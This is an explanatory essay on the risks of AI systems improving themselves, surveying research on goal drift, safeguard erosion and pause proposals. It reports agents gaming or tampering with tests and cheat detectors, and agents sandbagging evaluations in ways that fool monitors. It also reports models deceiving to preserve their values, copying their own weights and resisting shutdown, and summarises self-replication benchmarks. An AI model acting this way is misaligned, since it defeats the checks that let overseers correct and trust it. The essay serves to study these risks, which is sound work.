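Selection can also reduce cheating. In AIDE², reward hacking became less frequent as the research agent improved, probably because the outer loop graded each solution on private data, where tricks that fitted only the public score didn't help. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the agent could edit the code that contained the detector, so the same pressure to score well rewarded tampering with it.

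### Misevolution

Safeguards can weaken even when no version cheats. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for harm that emerges as an agent improves itself, without an attacker. They looked at changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows. In two of the experiments, they measured how often an agent refused requests for harmful code:

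| What changed | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds of programming tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The optimised workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task and combined them by choosing the best, which is a sensible way to write better programs. Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to choose the most detailed answer, and a detailed answer to a harmful request does more harm than a vague one. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the fall in refusals. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do:

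0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the example shows how retrying can undo a safeguard that works on most single attempts.

An agent's memory can suddenly change its behaviour. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned that refunds bring good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. In a related test, leading models with a memory of past cases acted against the interests of the user or the company over 60% of the time, but never did so without the memory. The experimenters had written those past cases themselves, so the test shows that a misleading record can corrupt an agent's judgement, but not how often an agent would build up such a record.

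Changes to weights had a slower effect. Models that trained on programming problems they had written themselves became steadily less safe, although the training data contained nothing harmful. This resembles the catastrophic forgetting in SEAL. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But a tool can be insecure from the start, so this figure measures careless programming as much as any change over time.

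These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the fixes were a sentence or two in a prompt. A company could do much more, such as testing refusals in every round and rejecting any version that did worse. But the refusal test would then be part of the selection, and versions could adapt to its quirks as they do to any other benchmark. Some safety tests therefore have to stay outside the loop, as held-out tests do.

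### Drift over many generations

Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of preserving the intended goals, independently of the others. The chance that all of the first 100 generations preserve them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each generation independently has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals and safeguards, the chance that they survive ten generations is about 90%. For the same chance of surviving 100 generations, each generation has to preserve them about 99.9% of the time. A loop that produces a version every few hours could reach 100 generations within weeks, while new leading models arrive months apart.

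The calculation assumes that a lost goal stays lost. Now suppose instead that people have a 20% chance of finding and correcting the fault in each later generation. In the long run, the share of generations with the right goals is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

If the chance of correction is only 1%, the share falls to 50%. The chance may well fall just when people need it most, because a version whose goals have changed may be doing some of the checking. If a single bad version could do permanent harm, the chance of never having one matters more than the 95%, and that chance is still 37%.

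The assumption of independence also matters. If the 1% risk in every generation comes from one flaw in a method they all use, either every generation fails or none does, and the chance of getting through 100 generations is 99%. A shared cause makes an unbroken run more likely, but a shared blind spot makes checks much weaker. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 0.1% if they are independent, but 10% if they all have the same blind spot.

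In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) apply this point to a common plan for keeping advanced AI safe. Under the plan, people first confirm that one generation of agents has no hidden agenda. Those agents help to show that the next generation is safe, and that generation then helps to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent ever sabotages the work.

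One argument is that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Scientists in other fields have held mistaken theories for decades and eventually corrected them after later experiments failed. In alignment, the work of giving AI the goals people intend, the failed experiment could be the release of a dangerous system.

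Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk that the rare misalignment in its current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. Nobody has run a line of self-built models long enough to see whether their goals drift.

### Would an AI protect its own goals?

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a reason to expect less drift in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An AI judges a proposed change by its current goals. An AI that wants to collect books will reject a change that would make it enjoy burning them, because it would then destroy its collection. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal, with a few exceptions, such as when changing it would win the cooperation of others.

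This would help if the goals were right to begin with, but it would lead an AI with the wrong goals to resist correction. AISI's *RepliBench* summarises some experimental evidence for this, from research at Anthropic in which training rewarded models for acting against their values. Some models behaved deceptively to keep those values, and tried to copy their own weights out of the company's control.

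Omohundro's argument applies to an AI that chooses its successor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, test scores determined which versions were most likely to have descendants, so an agent's own goals could affect the outcome only through the edits it proposed. The argument becomes more relevant as AI takes over more of the designing and judging of new versions.

An AI that wants to preserve its goals also needs a way to tell whether a successor shares them. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an ideal case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it has to establish a general principle, for every claim X that the successor might rely on:

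if the successor proves X, then X is true

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits what a parent can prove about its successor. If both use the same consistent axioms, the parent can prove "if the successor proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. It therefore can't approve the successor in general. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

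Later work found partial workarounds for the problem, including methods that replace proof with probability. Current agents do not require proofs, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from building successors. But they have to judge a successor by tests, which can miss the same things human tests miss.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI would have reason to fear a more capable successor, for the same reasons people fear a more capable AI. The successor might not share the AI's goals, and the AI might be unable to stop it. If the AI didn't know how to align the successor, it might decline to build it. On this view, the harder alignment is, the less likely an AI is to start an intelligence explosion of its own accord.

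The argument that an AI would refuse to make successors is strongest for an independent AI that understands the risk and is free to refuse. It is much weaker when a company runs the loop, because versions that refuse leave no descendants and selection favours those that comply. An AI might also accept changes to its harness, since these don't alter its weights and seem less likely to change what it wants. And if a rival is about to build a more capable AI anyway, refusing may not protect anything.

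An AI may not treat even a perfect copy of itself as an ally. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an AI's goals may refer to itself, in which case a copy's success would not matter to the original. Several models that had resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed, which suggests that they place some value on their copies. But SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting versions of a job, and the copies attacked one another's work despite having identical weights.

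### Copies outside the laboratory

Researchers can stop a loop that runs on their own computers, but they may not be able to stop one that has copied itself elsewhere. AISI's RepliBench tests four abilities that an AI would need to copy itself this way: obtaining its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and staying there. In the first results, from 2025, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts at 15 of the 20 kinds of task. It failed at others, such as passing the identity checks that banks use.

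AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the best success rate on 11 of these kinds of task rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. The tasks are simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without detection. AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

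*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process, from hacking a machine to installing a copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period. The targets were deliberately easy, and the Claude and OpenAI models installed a copy of a different, freely available model because they had no access to their own weights. The test stayed the same, so the increase is more informative than the individual success rates.

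In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves between cheap household devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that one openly available model reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. The machines had weak security and were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, said the experiment had been engineered to succeed and showed no self-replication at all. Anthropic itself called the success rate an upper bound.

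A model can also spread without improving. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that perfect copies don't evolve, because selection has no differences to act on. To improve, a runaway model would have to alter its copies and test them, which takes computing power. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a model spread across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. ELITE, the cheapest of the self-improving programming agents, used about a million tokens for each attempted edit to itself. At that rate, one edit would take the boxes about a month, though perhaps less if they could process input faster than they generate text.

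If altered copies did spread, nobody would set the criteria for selecting among them. The copies that spread fastest and were hardest to remove would become the most common, whatever their goals.

### Cheating that spreads

Behaviour can spread between agents even when no weights are copied. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

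Rejecting the cheat did not always stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it, possibly because the record showed them a working method. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. By the end of the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour had cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of the whole network cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, but 20% did if the record didn't label it.

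Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The experiments are somewhat artificial, because cheating was the only way to pass and Vaid planted most of the first cheats. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

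The findings apply to self-improvement because an archive of successful versions is a shared record of accepted work. The agents in a loop read earlier code and scores to decide what to try next. If one cheat gets through, later agents may learn from the archive how to do it and that the system allows it. Vaid found that adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Deleting the cheat from the record might work better, but nobody has tested this.

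A faster loop makes all of these faults harder to contain. If people need 60 days to notice, trace and correct a fault, a loop that produces a new version every 60 days passes it to one successor in that time, while a loop that produces one every two days passes it to 30.

### AI as a safety researcher

The main reply is that AI can also speed up safety research. Anthropic's evidence includes an experiment with weak supervisors, in which Claude agents closed 97% of the gap and two human researchers closed 23%. The researchers had tuned four known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

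Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on new kinds of task, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best method made performance in programming worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' top ideas at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the idea too simply, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

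The agents also cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it instructed the strong model to choose that answer and did not use the weak supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified such cases. Wen and colleagues had also let the agents submit unlimited solutions for scoring, which makes it easier to select one that scored well by luck. They found that a limit prevented this only when it was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

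In an August 2026 follow-up that was closer to real safety work, Anthropic had Claude agents train models to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For deception, they closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for experienced researchers. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results, so the comparison favours the agents. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

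The most relevant test for self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training. A weaker model can therefore do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least for faults that a benchmark can measure. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

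Another Claude model read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. Anthropic thinks this review caught most of the cheating, because current models tend to reveal plans to cheat in their written reasoning, but it doesn't assume that future models will.

Bowkis and colleagues would not find these results surprising or very reassuring. They expect AI to do well at research with a clear score. They worry about judgements with no such score, such as whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in a more capable system that can recognise a test. This is another case of premise 2, and here the lack of a good test slows safety research more than capabilities research. If such judgements take up half the time in safety research and AI makes the other half instant, safety research can only go twice as fast. A company whose capabilities research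 had sped up by more than that would fall further behind on safety each year.

### Pauses, limits and laws

If safety research can't keep up, the alternative is to slow the rest of AI development. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the development of leading models, and that it expected to do so itself if its rivals verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was then preparing to go public. A pause that binds every company would hurt the leader less than stopping alone, so the offer is consistent with both concern and self-interest.

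A pause would be hard to verify. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses ordinary computing equipment, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. More efficient algorithms would make verification harder still, because smaller training runs are harder to find. Countries would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides, and treaties of this kind have taken decades to build. A ban on large training runs would not cover loops that edit only a harness, such as ELITE, which cost $8 for one run.

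A single company can stop much more easily. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains these models without a live connection and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This shows that a company can stop quickly when something goes wrong, but it is weaker evidence about long pauses, because eleven days did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position.

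The SAFE AI Act, a draft US law, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, put government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for some of the unintended harm their models do to others. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have already replaced the best AI researchers.

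A limit on growth also requires a way to measure it. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR's estimates of the company's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A company close to the limit would have a reason to prefer the lower figure. Its models might also hide some of their ability. AISI has found that models can deliberately do badly on tests when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automatic monitors. It had not caught any model doing this without being told to.

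On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

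Many governments could sign a commitment to human control without agreeing on what control requires. A person who approves a thousand changes a day without reading them has only formal control. If people had to understand each change before approving it, the software loop could run only as fast as they could read, and every company and country would gain an advantage by reading less carefully than its rivals.
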